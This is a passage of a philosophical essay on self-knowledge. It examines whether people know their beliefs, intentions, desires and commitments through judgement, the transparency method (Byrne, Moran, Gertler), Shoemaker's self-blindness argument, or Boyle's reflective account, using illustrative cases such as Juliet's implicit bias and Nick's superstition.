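The obvious worry about both Peacocke and Silins is that moving from an episode to a lasting state is a step people can get wrong. Silins himself gives the example of someone who judges that her flight leaves at noon and then realises that she doesn't believe this and never did. Her judgement was sincere, but it was a slip. If people can judge something without believing it, it seems that Marta must be assuming that judging and believing normally go together, which would make her self-knowledge inferential after all.

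Silins replies that if every such gap required a further belief to bridge it, that belief would usually be fallible too and would need another, so hardly any fallible belief would be justified. This seems right. Peacocke describes people as "relying on the holding of the normal relations between judgment and belief", and a person can rely on something without having a belief about it, just as she relies on her eyes without first checking that they work.

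But the reply doesn't close the gap. In *A Simple Theory of Introspection*, on The Brains Blog, Declan Smithies says that feeling warm gives a person a conclusive reason to believe that she feels warm, because she can have that reason only if the belief is true. Judging that it is snowing also gives her a reason to think she believes it is snowing, but she might not believe it. So Marta may know without inference that she believes the bank opens on Saturday, and still not be directly aware of believing it. Knowledge without inference is easily confused with direct awareness because neither involves working something out from evidence.

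In *Knowing What One Believes*, Roche argues that the judgement a person reaches tends to match what she already believed, as long as she takes in no new information and makes no new use of what she has stored. If she has an explicit belief, considering the question should trigger the endorsement stored in her memory. If she has an implicit belief, she will readily assent, because being ready to assent is part of having an implicit belief. But if Marta hears on the radio, while she is considering the question, that the branch has closed, her judgement may reflect the news rather than what she already believed.

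This is persuasive for beliefs about opening hours, but largely because Roche considers beliefs that consist in a stored endorsement or a readiness to assent, and a person's judgement is bound to be a good guide to those. If believing something also requires living as though it were true, a person could pass his test perfectly and still not believe it.

### Juliet

Schwitzgebel imagines such a person, Juliet, a white American philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence. She finds the case for equality compelling and argues for it sincerely and often. Yet when she looks around the room on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when a black student makes an insightful comment than when a white or Asian student does. On a hiring committee, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black applicant is intelligent.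 All this affects her grading. She may even know this about herself and try to correct for it.

She reaches this judgement every time she considers the matter, so it isn't a slip like the one about the flight. Does she believe that the races are equally intelligent?

Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler would say that Juliet's conscious judgement is an excellent guide to her belief. They think belief is the part of the mind that responds to evidence and argument, and Gendler calls automatic reactions "aliefs" instead. On this view, inner awareness doesn't reveal Juliet's aliefs, and a black student deciding whether to take her class has more reason to care about those than about her beliefs.

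Schwitzgebel doubts that the mind divides neatly into opinions that respond to evidence and habits that don't. Habits do respond to evidence. For example, someone who starts using a new car park soon sets off in the right direction without thinking. People's considered opinions are often less responsive. Juliet's opinion is tied to her liberal politics, and Schwitzgebel suspects that many liberals would be very slow to give it up if good evidence against it emerged.

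David Hunter would say that Juliet believes the races are *unequal*, and that she is alienated from this belief as a smoker can be from a craving. Peacocke describes a milder case, an administrator who sincerely judges that foreign degrees are as good as her own country's but whose hiring decisions show that she doesn't believe it. If descriptions like these are correct, awareness of a judgement can mislead people about what they believe. Juliet would be right about what she is judging, and if Silins is right, she would also be justified in saying that she believes it, but she would be wrong.

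Hunter's description leaves out a lot, including how Juliet reasons when she reflects and which side she takes in an argument. It is also doubtful that her reactions amount to a belief. According to The Brains Blog's *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, implicit attitudes don't support inference in the general and systematic way that beliefs do.

Perhaps Juliet's belief comes and goes. Darrell Rowbottom takes this view of some such cases, and Roche reports that Zimmerman says something similar about the administrator, that she gains the belief when she makes the judgement and loses it when her attention moves on. Juliet would then be right every time she checked, because checking would produce the belief. But Schwitzgebel asks what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race. People do not stop believing things when they think about something else, so this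 view seems to abandon the idea of standing belief altogether.

Gertler appears to hold that people like Juliet have both beliefs. Juliet would then discover only one of them through inner awareness, and she would be right to say "I believe they are equal" but wrong to add "and I don't believe they are unequal". Schwitzgebel finds this confusing unless one also explains in which respects Juliet thinks and acts like an egalitarian and in which she does not. After that explanation, he sees nothing useful in adding that she believes both.

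Schwitzgebel himself thinks Juliet is in between believing in equality and not believing in it. He compares her to Villia, who is scrupulously honest except about her dating life. Whether Villia counts as honest depends on who is asking and why, and a careful answer would just describe what she is like. Believing something involves a cluster of dispositions, and Juliet has only some of those that go with believing in equality. On this account, inner awareness gives her access to manifestations of one part of the cluster. When she says "I believe it", that isn't quite true or quite false, and looking inwards more carefully wouldn't help, because the rest of the answer depends on how she treats people.

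The dispute is partly about how to use the word "belief", as Schwitzgebel admits. His main reason for not equating belief with sincere judgement is practical. He thinks that doing so would make it too easy for people to regard themselves as free of prejudice. Smithies instead defines believing something as being disposed to judge it when one considers the question. By this definition, Juliet believes in equality and can always find out what she believes. But a contributor to The Brains Blog's *Book Symposium* (2021) objects that this leaves unexplained how people know their beliefs in the more usual sense.

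Whichever definition one prefers, Juliet's awareness of her judgement is a good guide to what she will say in a debate but not to how she will grade. Her case is imaginary, so it doesn't establish how often people are divided like this. Schwitzgebel thinks that depends on what the belief is about. When someone tells him that John has replaced Georgia as head of department, many of his dispositions change at once, and he starts putting his forms in John's box. But beliefs that reflect people's values and commitments change slowly and with effort. If he is right, conscious judgements are most reliable as a guide to beliefs like Marta's about the bank, which her friends have least reason to ask about.

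### Pangs, decisions and wants

Peacocke's proposal fits Marta's belief about the bank better than it fits her wish for another child. A judgement supports ascribing a belief to oneself because people form beliefs by judging. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Sarah Paul (2012) extends the idea to intentions. Deciding to do something is normally enough for intending to do it, so someone who decides to ring her sister has good reason to think that she intends to.

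Marta's pang differs from a decision in that having it didn't make her want another child. If the pang and the wish are connected at all, the pang is an effect of a wish she already had. A distinctive feel wouldn't change this, since a passing mood could produce the same feeling. To find out whether the wish is lasting, she would still have to consider whether the longing came back and what she did about it, and that looks like inference.

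Decisions have a different limitation. If Marta decides on New Year's Eve to put her family first, she has the intention at once, but not yet the goal, in the sense of something she tends to pursue across situations. Schwitzgebel writes that whenever he thinks about it, being a good father seems vastly more important to him than writing a few more essays. Yet he leaves for work early and comes home late, his mind wanders on family holidays, and his own growing prestige elates him more than his son's successes at school. He can at best answer "kind of" when his wife asks whether he really believes that family matters more.

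## Answering questions about one's own mind by considering the world

When a friend asks Marta whether she believes the bank opens on Saturday, she probably just thinks about the bank's hours. She doesn't search her mind for a belief, and she needn't notice any thought or feeling that expresses one. If she can answer correctly this way, she can know she has a standing belief without being aware of the belief itself or of any sign of it.

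The philosopher Gareth Evans (1982) gave the example of being asked whether he thought there would be a third world war. He wrote that to answer, he would have to attend to "precisely the same outward phenomena" as if someone had asked him whether there would be one. Presumably he would think about armies and alliances, not about himself. Philosophers call this way of answering the transparency method, because a person looks through her belief, as if through glass, at what it is about.

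Gertler points out that people don't have to consider the world to answer questions about their own minds. Someone who remembers telling a friend this morning that she feared a war could work out from that memory alone that she expects one. But considering the world would still be an important method if it were only the usual one.

### Byrne's rule

It is odd that this works, because whether there will be a war depends on governments, not on Evans's state of mind. Byrne (2011), in *Transparency, Belief, Intention*, thinks that once Evans has concluded that there will be a war, he infers that he believes there will be one. This inference is a very poor argument, because many things are true that Evans never believed.

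Byrne, in *Knowing What I Want*, defends the step by treating it as a rule, which he calls BEL:

> If p, believe that you believe that p.

A person follows BEL when she recognises that some claim p is true and for that reason comes to believe that she believes it. The rule "If the clouds are dark grey, believe that it will rain soon" is decent, but someone can follow it perfectly and still end up with a false belief. Anyone who follows BEL will be right about what she believes, because recognising that something is true, such as that the bank opens on Saturday, requires believing it.

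Someone who tries to follow the rule but fails can still reach a true belief about her own mind. Suppose the branch stopped opening on Saturdays last month and Marta hasn't heard. She can't follow the rule, because the bank doesn't open on Saturday, but she still concludes that it does. When she then thinks that she believes this, she is right about what she believes, even though she is mistaken about the bank. Her grounds for believing it don't matter either. A man who expects to meet a beautiful stranger because a fortune-teller told him so can still know that he expects it.

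The method also doesn't work for finding out what other people believe. If Marta moved from "the bank opens on Saturday" to "my sister believes the bank opens on Saturday", she would often be wrong. So Byrne can explain why people have privileged access to their own beliefs.

He concedes that a belief can be true without being knowledge. But he replies that beliefs formed in this way could not easily have been false, and that the burden of proof is on anyone who denies that such an ordinary way of answering questions yields knowledge. That seems reasonable. However, Roche points out that trying to follow BEL is certain to succeed only if concluding something is enough for believing it, and people like Juliet, who judge one thing but act as if another were true, cast doubt on that.

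### Moran on making up one's mind

Richard Moran (2001) accepts that people answer questions about their beliefs by thinking about the world, but denies that they infer anything. In his view, when Marta considers whether the bank opens on Saturday, she is deciding what to think, and when she says "I believe it does", she commits herself to its being true. She speaks with authority because it is up to her what to conclude, not because she has an especially good view of her own mind. Moran thinks someone who couldn't answer this way would be estranged from herself and less than fully rational.

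Byrne objects that people have often made up their minds already. He recalls that Obama was born in Hawaii, and so knows without deliberating that he believes it. Moran could answer that Byrne still stands by what he recalls and would give it up if he found good reason to. That is probably true, but then "deciding what to think" can involve little more than continuing to accept what one remembers. The disagreement also matters when a person's present verdict differs from her settled outlook, because a decision she reaches today is not a report of what she has thought for years.

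### Toes, bicycles and spilt salt

Gertler thinks the method can't explain how people know the beliefs they already have. She compares BEL to a rule for finding out whether your toes are wiggling: try to wiggle them, and if you succeed, believe that they are wiggling. Following this rule will give you a true belief, but you can't use it to find out whether your toes were already wiggling when a friend asked. In the same way, Marta might say she believes it is raining only because the question made her look out of the window.

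Byrne answers that he never proposed examining the evidence later to find out what someone had believed earlier. That describes his proposal accurately, but if Marta is allowed to look out of the window when using the method, she may learn only about a belief she has just formed.

The obvious remedy is to answer without looking out of the window for new evidence. Someone asked about bicycles on the moon quickly concludes that there are none, because she knows that nobody lives there and that astronauts would have no use for a bicycle. She has probably uncovered an implicit belief. Gertler agrees, but she thinks that this restriction makes the person look inward rather than outward. She imagines a diner facing a mirrored wall whose companion asks whether she can see in the mirror who is sitting behind her. Although the diner is interested in somebody behind her, she has to look straight ahead.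 If she turned round, she could no longer answer the question as her companion meant it.

This is a good objection to Evans's wording, since he said he would use whatever procedure he had for settling the question about the world, and for rain that includes looking outside. It is less clear that the objection shows people looking inward in any sense that involves inner awareness. Marta can follow the restriction by leaving her phone in her bag. The information comes from her memory, but she is still thinking about the bank, and Gertler accepts that people in this position are not thinking about their evidence *as* evidence in their minds. Gertler insists that they must be able to tell stored information from new information. That may be true, but for most purposes they only need to avoid looking anything up.

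Roche, who accepts the restriction, argues that it also deals with the toes case, because someone who lacks a belief will then tend not to reach the judgement either. He excludes new uses of old information too. For example, a person might already have three beliefs which together imply that Joe Biden will be the next president, but put them together only when somebody asks. Drawing a new conclusion like this is harder to avoid than looking out of a window, because working something out quickly can feel a lot like remembering it.

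Gertler's remaining objection is that a stored belief can differ from the judgement a person reaches now, even if she uses no new evidence. Nick's family taught him that spilling salt brings bad luck. He now knows this is a superstition, but whenever he spills some he has a sense of doom and has to throw a pinch over his shoulder. In self-destructive moods he spills salt on purpose and doesn't throw any. If Nick considers whether spilling salt brings bad luck, he will say that it doesn't and that he doesn't believe it does. If he instead pictures the grains falling and notices his dread, he may admit that he still believes it.

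Gendler would say that Nick's superstition isn't a real belief, but that depends on how one uses the word. It might also seem absurd for him to announce, "Spilling salt doesn't bring bad luck, but I believe it does." Gertler replies that people say such things to their therapists all the time, and that admitting it may be Nick's first step towards getting rid of the belief. A better defence of the method is that Nick also believes that spilling salt is harmless, so what the method tells him is true. Gertler grants this, but the method still misses his other belief. Byrne himself allows that someone who believes one thing might have behavioural evidence that she also believes the opposite. So he and Gertler may disagree less about Nick than about how much of people's knowledge of their own beliefs the method has to explain.

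Lucy seems to me a more serious problem for the method than Nick, because she isn't being superstitious. She has long believed that she will marry her boyfriend, Schroeder, and most of what she knows supports this. When someone asks what she thinks the future holds, she happens to be worried about money, so Schroeder's poor prospects come to mind and she says she doubts that they will ever marry. Gertler bases the example loosely on a study by Timothy Wilson and Dolores Kraft (1993), who noted that people explaining their feelings about a partner tend to give reasons that are plausible and easy to put into words, but that may not be what causes the feelings. Lucy hasn't looked anything up. Roche could say that she is making new use of old information, but she has no obvious way to notice that she is doing so.

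### What shall I do?

Byrne thinks that if people can learn what they believe by considering the world, the same method should work for mental states in general. If people learned about their desires through a separate mechanism, one would expect that mechanism to fail in a few people, who would know what they believed but have to watch their own behavior to learn whether they wanted a beer. There don't seem to be any such people.

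Marta's brother Tomas makes a useful test. He judges that exercise matters and often says so, but he hasn't exercised for six years.

Byrne proposes that people learn what they intend by starting from the thought "I will do it" and inferring "I intend to do it". He rejects the view that they do so by asking which option is best. A listless person can know that going to a party would be best without intending to go, and someone mixing a drink can intend to pour the vodka before the orange juice while thinking that neither order is better. The inference from "I will" to "I intend" doesn't always hold. A runner may expect a marathon to wear down his shoes without intending to wear them down, and a badly prepared student may predict "I'm going to fail" without intending to fail. Byrne suggests that people don't draw the inference when they think their belief about what they will do rests on good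 evidence.

Suppose Tomas asks himself what to do tomorrow and decides to run before work. That settles what he intends, at least for tonight. The method creates the state it reports, but this isn't a problem here because the point of deciding is to create an intention. Moran's account therefore fits this case well. But the decision doesn't settle whether Tomas will still intend to run when his alarm goes off, and it doesn't make exercising one of his goals. And if his wife asks whether he still has the intention he announced in January, making a fresh decision could hide the fact that he had dropped it by February.

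Tomas is a particular problem for Byrne's account because he knows his own record. He might say, "I intend to run tomorrow, but I doubt that I will." If he is right, he knows his intention without believing that he will run, which is the belief Byrne says he infers it from. Some philosophers would deny that Tomas intends to run, because they hold that nobody can intend to do something without believing that they will do it. Byrne acknowledges that others dispute this and relies on more typical cases, in which people believe they will do what they intend. *The transparency of intention* argues that neither Byrne's account nor Moran's explains how people know their intentions.

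### What would be good?

Several critics doubt that any question about the world can replace "Do I want it?". Byrne thinks they gave up too soon. When a companion asks whether he would like sushi or Indian food, he thinks about the food, the décor and the trip across town. Marcus, in *Knowing what you Want*, starts from a similar case, in which a starving diner looks more closely at the menu to find out what he wants. Byrne's rule, which he calls DES, is that if doing something is a desirable option, you should believe that you want to do it. By "desirable" he means roughly pleasant or appealing, not best overall. Someone can want sushi while preferring curry, and he can go to dinner with the boring publisher of his poetry because that is the wisest thing to do, without wanting to go.

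Unlike BEL, DES can lead someone to a false belief about their own mind. Byrne describes lying miserably on the sofa, knowing that a bike ride by the river would be enjoyable but not wanting to go. He thinks that people in this state don't usually wrongly conclude that they want to ride. They notice that they intend to stay where they are although there is nothing to be said for it, and they would be unlikely to stay if they wanted to ride.

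Byrne's exception deals with the sofa case but not with Tomas's. Every morning Tomas judges that a run would be pleasant and that another hour's sleep would be too, and he sleeps. Since sleeping is desirable, the exception doesn't apply, and by DES he should believe that he wants to run. Perhaps on some mornings he does want to run, a little. But after six years, he would be unwise to conclude that he has any strong or lasting desire to exercise. Even in the sofa case, the person avoids a mistake by thinking about himself, not about the merits of cycling.

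Someone who answers by considering the world can also overlook a desire she has. Byrne adds a rule by which someone who finds an option undesirable concludes that she doesn't want it. But Marta could sincerely judge that another baby would make her life worse and still long for one.

Philosophers still disagree about this extension of the method. Webber (2016) argues that Moran's account can cover desires only if people already have some other way of knowing what they want, whereas Roche (2023), in *Introspection, transparency, and desire*, starts from Byrne's work and defends a transparency theory. Byrne allows that people may be less secure about some of their desires than others. He imagines an office worker, Jim, who says he wants a cup of tea. Hardly anyone would doubt him, and Jim justifies their trust by drinking the tea when it comes. If Jim said he wanted to run the company, or to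 stay single for ever, people might reasonably wonder whether he really did. Marta's wish for another child is more like these ambitions than like wanting tea.

### What is worth caring about?

In *Attitude and Commitment*, Kloosterboer (2019) discusses questions such as "Do I value family over work?" and stresses that someone who has an attitude is committed to the view of the world that goes with it. On this approach, Tomas should consider whether exercise is worth caring about. He has no doubt that it is, which settles what he judges to be valuable. If he says "I value exercise", he takes on a commitment that his wife can remind him of.

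If valuing something also requires feeling and acting in certain ways, most of the question is still open. Tomas would also need to know whether it bothers him when another month goes by without a run, and whether he has ever given anything up for one. He can't learn this by thinking harder about the benefits of exercise. Doing so may even mislead him, since he will become more convinced that exercise matters and could mistake this for finding out how much he cares. People can also fail to keep commitments they sincerely made. So when Tomas says he values exercise, his wife has some reason to complain if he doesn't run, but very little reason to expect him to run.

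### "Am I brave?"

If Marta wants to know whether she is brave, it is hard to see what question about the world would give her the answer. She could ask whether courage is admirable, but cowards may admire it too. Asking whether the neighbour's dog is dangerous would tell her only what she believes about the dog. She could also ask whether she ought to run into a burning house to save a child, and decide that she would. That would give her a judgement and perhaps a conditional intention, but someone could have both and still not go in.

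The method has some chance of working for beliefs, intentions and desires because each has an object, and there can be reasons for or against believing it, doing it or wanting it. If a person responds to reasons, thinking about the object has some bearing on the attitude. Whether Marta is brave depends on what she does when she is afraid. Bravery, like loyalty, isn't a stance towards a particular object, so she can't find out whether she is brave by weighing an object's merits. She also can't become brave by concluding that there is good reason to be, as she can come to believe something by concluding that it is true. Moran's account therefore doesn't help here any more than Byrne's does.

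The transparency method is supposed to work only in a person's own case. If "Am I brave?" counts as a question about the world because it is about how Marta behaves, her sister can answer it in the same way and from the same facts, possibly better.

The method helps a little with traits that include attitudes. An honest person presumably thinks that lying is wrong, and Marta can find out whether she thinks so by considering lying, but she can't find out how often she lies that way. Similarly, if Tomas's doctor asks whether he will be exercising a year from now, Tomas would do better to think about what he has done over the last six years than about the benefits of exercise.

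### Inference and inner awareness

Whether the method gives people non-inferential knowledge depends partly on whether they make an inference when they use it, as Byrne says and Moran denies. Cassam (2011), in *Knowing What You Believe*, argues against Moran that the resulting knowledge is inferential.

But even on Byrne's account, the inference is unlike Marta's reasoning about her loyalty. She infers that she is loyal from evidence about herself, namely what she did when her sister lost her job, whereas the bank's opening hours aren't evidence about her. Her conclusion that she believes the bank opens on Saturday is safe only because she couldn't have started from that premise without believing it. So it seems she can know about a simple standing belief without any evidence about herself, provided that she adds nothing new and her judgement matches what she has stored. She relies on both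 conditions, normally without checking either. The same goes for an intention on the day she forms it. But if she wants to know whether a desire or value is lasting, her verdict about its object is only one piece of evidence, and she will need others.

On Byrne's account, the method requires only the concept of belief and a general ability to reason about the world, not inner awareness. Marta would still get a true answer by trying to follow BEL even if her judgement about the bank didn't feel like anything to her and she wasn't aware of making it. Matthew Boyle thinks considering the world in this way presupposes an implicit awareness of one's own state, but Byrne (2025), in *Comment on Matt Boyle's Transparency and Reflection*, doubts that Boyle has shown this.

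Inner awareness seems to work best where considering the world fails. Cassam discusses a nervous passenger who can't help thinking that the plane will crash, although she knows there is no real evidence that it will. She can't discover that she is having this thought by considering whether the plane will crash, because her answer would be no. Cassam thinks she knows she is having it because she is aware of saying it to herself. Nick has to notice his dread before he can tell that he still believes the old superstition, since thinking about salt won't reveal this. But the dread lasts only as long as he pictures the salt falling, and he has to infer the lasting belief from the dread.

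## Views on which a belief or commitment includes knowledge of itself

On Byrne's account, Marta makes a small inference from the bank's hours to her own belief about them. Other philosophers think she needs no inference, because her belief about the bank already includes some knowledge or awareness that she has it, perhaps even while she is thinking about lunch.

*Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge* (Parrott 2017) describes two directions of dependence between a person's mental state and her belief that she is in it. The state might depend on her having a true belief about it, in which case she couldn't be in the state without realising it. Or her belief might depend on her really being in the state, in which case she couldn't be wrong when she says she is in it. Neither implies the other. For example, someone who knew about every belief she had could still think she had some that she didn't.

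### A man who cannot see his own beliefs

Sydney Shoemaker defended a dependence of the first sort, partly by attacking the idea of an inner sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, inner-sense theorists such as David Armstrong think the mind contains something like a scanner, which takes mental states as input and produces representations of them. Presumably, then, an intelligent person who had the concept of belief could lack the scanner, as some people lack eyesight, and could find out what he believed only by the methods he would use on a stranger. Shoemaker calls this condition self-blindness and argues that no rational person could have it.

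His main argument, which MIT OpenCourseWare (2015) presents in a set of course notes, concerns a man called George. It goes roughly like this:

1. George is as rational as anyone and understands the word "believe", but he is self-blind.
2. He can see that "It's snowing, but I don't believe it is" is an absurd thing to assert, so he never asserts it.
3. If someone asks whether he believes it is snowing, he can see that he should say yes whenever he would also say that it is snowing.
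4. He wants to cooperate with other people, and they need to know what he takes for granted, so he has reason to tell them.
5. He therefore behaves in ways that provide "the best possible evidence" that he is as aware of his beliefs as a normal person is.
6. So he isn't self-blind after all.

If nothing George said or did would ever distinguish him from someone who knew her own beliefs, it is fair to doubt that he lacks anything. But according to step 3, he manages this by considering whether it is snowing and answering accordingly, which is very close to Byrne's rule BEL. Fricke, in *Reasoning and self-Knowledge*, finds versions of the same idea in Shoemaker and Byrne. So George may well know what he believes, but only because he has a good method, not because believing something includes knowing that one believes it. Before anyone asks him, he might have only a way to find out what he believes.

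Shoemaker also argues from deliberation. As Fricke reports the argument, people can't rationally revise their beliefs without knowing that they have them, in part because they can't see a problem with an inconsistent set of propositions unless they are aware of believing them. Fricke thinks this is mistaken, and Marta's case suggests why. When she hears that the branch has closed for good, she can see that a closed branch doesn't open on Saturdays. The conflict she sees is between two claims about a bank. She has to accept both claims to be troubled by it, which is why inconsistent claims in a novel wouldn't trouble her, but she may not have to notice that she accepts them.

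André Gallois uses the case of a creationist who becomes convinced of evolution to argue that a self-blind person would end up irrational. If the man never knew that he *believed* life was six thousand years old, Gallois says, he will instead remember that yesterday life *was* six thousand years old, which contradicts what he now thinks. In Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011), Byrne replies that the man won't remember this. An animal with no concept of belief stops taking something to be true when it learns otherwise, and memory would be useless if it worked differently. The convert could likewise change his mind without realising it. He would miss a chance to learn from having been wrong, but that doesn't seem irrational.

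Even if George is impossible, the scanner might still exist. Kind argues in *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox* (2003) that Shoemaker conflates introspective awareness with self-knowledge. Showing that every rational person has self-knowledge doesn't show how they get it, and they might all get it from an inner sense. Another possible reply, from MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on the same topic (2015), is that perhaps a mind whose self-knowledge had failed completely would also be completely irrational, and no mind can be completely irrational. In that case nobody could be self-blind, but the scanner could still give people their self-knowledge.

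Shoemaker's argument therefore makes it plausible that a rational person with the concept of belief can know what she believes. It gives much less support to the claim that her beliefs contain this knowledge.

### What Shoemaker thinks believing involves

Shoemaker bases that claim on functionalism, the view that a state is a belief because of its causal role. Marta's belief about the bank leads her to plan a Saturday errand and to mention the opening hours to her husband. Because she is also rational and has the concept of belief, she will say "I believe it does" when asked and be ready to defend or withdraw the claim. Shoemaker thinks that in someone like Marta, the belief's causal role is also enough for her to believe that she has it. Nothing in her mind has to detect the first belief and produce a second.

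In his 2009 version, as MIT OpenCourseWare summarises it, the second-order belief is itself a standing belief, which would give Marta lasting self-knowledge. Even while asleep, she would believe that she believes the bank opens on Saturday.

If every belief came with a belief about it, Marta would also have a belief about that second belief, and so on without end. This regress is less of a problem than it sounds, because a person can have any number of implicit beliefs without storing each one. But it suggests that having a second-order belief takes little. It may be little more than a readiness to say "I believe the bank opens on Saturday" where she could equally have said "The bank opens on Saturday".

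Other philosophers who connect self-knowledge with rationality have narrower or broader accounts. Daniel Stoljar thinks a rational person who is in a conscious state will believe that she is in it, and he counts a belief as conscious when she attends to its content. His principle therefore applies to Marta's belief about Saturday only while she is thinking about Saturday, and it leaves out most of what she believes. Declan Smithies covers all of a rational person's beliefs, but only because he defines a belief as a disposition to judge.

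Extending the argument to desires is harder. MIT OpenCourseWare lists sentences about other attitudes that resemble the one about snow, such as "Please close the window, but I don't want you to" and "I'll be there, but I don't intend to be there". Both sound odd, though a secretary could say the first on her employer's behalf. In another example, the speaker says that going for a run is most desirable but that he doesn't want to go. Tomas could say that every morning truthfully and without absurdity.

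### Boyle on knowing it all along

Matthew Boyle thinks it is a mistake to treat a belief and the belief that one has it as separate, and then ask what keeps them in agreement. In *Transparent Self-Knowledge* (2011), he argues that Byrne's inferential approach faces a basic difficulty that a "reflective" approach avoids. He develops the reflective approach in his book *Transparency and Reflection* (2024), on which Byrne has written a comment.

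Boyle borrows a distinction from Sartre. Marta's belief is "positionally" about the bank, because the bank is its object. She is also "nonpositionally" conscious of the belief, which means she is implicitly aware of it without thinking about it. When she reflects, she makes this awareness explicit by applying the concept of belief to herself, and she doesn't need any new information to do so.

According to Boyle, a person can be aware of a belief without thinking about it, because the awareness lies in *how* she thinks about the world. People can be convinced that there will be a third world war, or merely suppose it for the sake of argument. What they have in mind is the same in both cases, but Boyle thinks they already distinguish implicitly between the two ways of representing it, and must do so to think rationally about the question. On this view, when Marta treats the Saturday opening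 as settled in planning her week, she is implicitly aware of believing in it.

Boyle says something similar about intentions. Tomas can think "I will run tomorrow" as a decision, or he can think "I will still be in bed at eight" as a forecast. When he is deciding whether to run, he considers what a run has to offer and works out what else he must do, such as setting an alarm. Boyle thinks Tomas shows by doing this that he understands the thought to express a decision.

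Boyle and Kriegel both locate the source of self-knowledge in the first-order state itself, where it is present before the person attends to it. But Kriegel's peripheral awareness is part of what a conscious experience feels like, so it stops when the experience does. Boyle's awareness need not feel like anything, and he says that it belongs to any state that represents the world, "whether occurrent or stative", which presumably includes Marta's standing belief. Some of his formulations are narrower, though. In passages from 2019 that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the person "consciously believes" something. A belief that is shaping Marta's plans for the week might qualify, but it is less clear that one she hasn't used for ten years would. Sartre also seems an unlikely source of support for anyone who wants to include every lasting attitude, given what he says about his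 hatred of Peter.

Byrne objects that Boyle hasn't shown that people are aware of their intentions in such cases. Someone who has decided to go shopping will plan how to get to the bus stop. Someone who expects his wife to force him to go at gunpoint will not think about shopping in the same way. This shows that the belief "I am going shopping" plays a different role in each case, but not that either man is aware of an intention. According to Byrne, Boyle can say that people treat such thoughts in ways that indicate the thoughts express decisions, but not that people *understand* them to express decisions.

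This is a strong objection, but Byrne needs something like the awareness he doubts. His account of intention makes an exception for predictions that people think rest on good evidence. Tomas must therefore be sensitive to whether he has predicted his run or decided on it. Otherwise, he would conclude that he intends to stay in bed every time he predicts that he will. Byrne can say that Tomas is aware only of his evidence, and Boyle can say that being aware of one's grounds is already a kind of self-awareness, which leaves a fairly small difference between them.

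### Commitments and dispositions

Tomas missed Marta's wedding to go to a football match. A year later he apologises, and she says "I forgive you" and means it. But whenever he arrives late for dinner, her old anger briefly returns, and she takes days to return his calls. Has she forgiven him?

Akeel Bilgrami and Annalisa Coliva would answer differently for attitudes that are commitments and attitudes that are only dispositions. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Bilgrami describes commitments as states we are prepared to criticise ourselves for not living up to, and to try to do better at living up to. He argues that nobody could be prepared to do this without believing that she had the commitment, so having a commitment involves knowing about it. A person can have a mere disposition without endorsing or even noticing it.

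On this division, Marta is committed to having forgiven her brother and is still disposed to resent him. If she snaps at him about the wedding, she will think she has let herself down. She doesn't hold herself to her resentment in the same way, and she might not know how much of it is left until he is late again.

Coliva's distinctive claim is that taking oneself to have a commitment, such as a belief, can constitute having it. Similarly, someone who sincerely says "I promise" is making a promise rather than reporting one she has already made. When Marta says "I forgive you", she likewise helps to make it true. Unlike Moran's account, Victoria McGeer's version of this idea doesn't depend on deliberation, so it can easily include desires. Someone who says she wants to go to the beach has committed herself to going when she gets the chance, or to telling people if she changes her mind. McGeer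 thinks people are often good at predicting their own behaviour because they can make their predictions come true.

This explains well how Marta can speak with authority about her forgiveness, but it is less clear how much that authority covers. If she is unkind to Tomas and it never bothers her, she may not have been committed, because Bilgrami requires her to be prepared to criticise herself. That preparedness is a disposition, and even a sincere avowal can't guarantee that she has it. A defender could say that the avowal binds her regardless, just as a promise binds someone who has no intention of keeping it. That would make it very hard for her to be wrong, but Tomas would then learn only what he is entitled to expect of her. Her avowal is less able to guarantee a commitment the more that commitment depends on how she will feel and behave.

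### Kate, Nick and a dog

People are sometimes wrong about their own attitudes. Kate trusts her mother without knowing it and, on her therapist's word, ascribes to herself a distrust she doesn't have, so her case is a problem for both of Parrott's directions. Shoemaker could reply that she isn't fully rational. Smithies thinks it is always irrational to believe something while believing that one doesn't believe it, even when misleading evidence is the cause. That seems harsh on Kate, who was only listening to an expert. Critics such as Hilary Kornblith and Quassim Cassam doubt that a standard of rationality demanding enough to guarantee self-knowledge applies to human beings.

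A better reply for the commitment view is that Kate is repeating a diagnosis rather than avowing anything. She hasn't committed herself to distrusting her mother, so she hasn't made it true that she does. But then some sincere sentences beginning "I believe" or "I trust" lack special authority, and people may not always be able to tell whether they are committing themselves to an attitude or diagnosing one.

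Nick has the opposite problem, because he denies a superstition about salt that still governs what he does. A defender of the commitment view can say that Nick isn't wrong about his commitment, because he is committed to salt being harmless despite having a contrary disposition. The same goes for Juliet, whose judgements about race conflict with her reactions, and for a self-deceived husband who insists that his marriage is happy but finds reasons to stay late at work.

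There is an independent way to check whether a counterexample is a disposition, so I think it would be unfair to accuse the defender of simply relabelling every counterexample as one. For example, if Nick is embarrassed when someone catches him throwing salt over his shoulder, his embarrassment is evidence of which side he is committed to. But the defender still concedes a lot, because on this reply Nick and Juliet have no special knowledge of their dispositions.

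Animals and infants seem to have beliefs too. A dog that waits beside the biscuit cupboard presumably believes there are biscuits inside but has no opinions about its beliefs. These philosophers can all accept this. Shoemaker restricts his claim to rational creatures with the concept of belief, and Boyle restricts his to rational animals. A dog has no commitments in Bilgrami's sense, because it doesn't criticise itself for failing to live up to them.

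But if Marta, at two years old, believed that there were biscuits in the cupboard without knowing that she believed it, then self-knowledge isn't part of belief as such. She gained it later, and Byrne could say that she did so by acquiring the concept of belief and a way of applying it. Boyle has the most room to reply, because the implicit awareness he describes doesn't involve applying any psychological concept. He thinks this awareness requires a different form of mind, though, so he would still have to say when a child acquires that form of mind.

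### Knowledge or only agreement

Suppose Marta can't believe that she believes something without actually believing it. Her beliefs about her beliefs are then always true, but it doesn't follow that she *knows* what she believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that knowledge usually depends on what it is about. For example, someone knows where her dog is only if her belief is sensitive to where the dog actually is. Crispin Wright thinks that applying a concept requires the possibility of error, so a guarantee of truth might even count against knowledge. Gwynne (2019), in *Transparency and Doxastic Self-Knowledge*, finds that accounts that capture what is distinctive about people's knowledge of their beliefs tend to have trouble explaining why it is knowledge, while accounts that explain this easily tend to make it too much like other knowledge.

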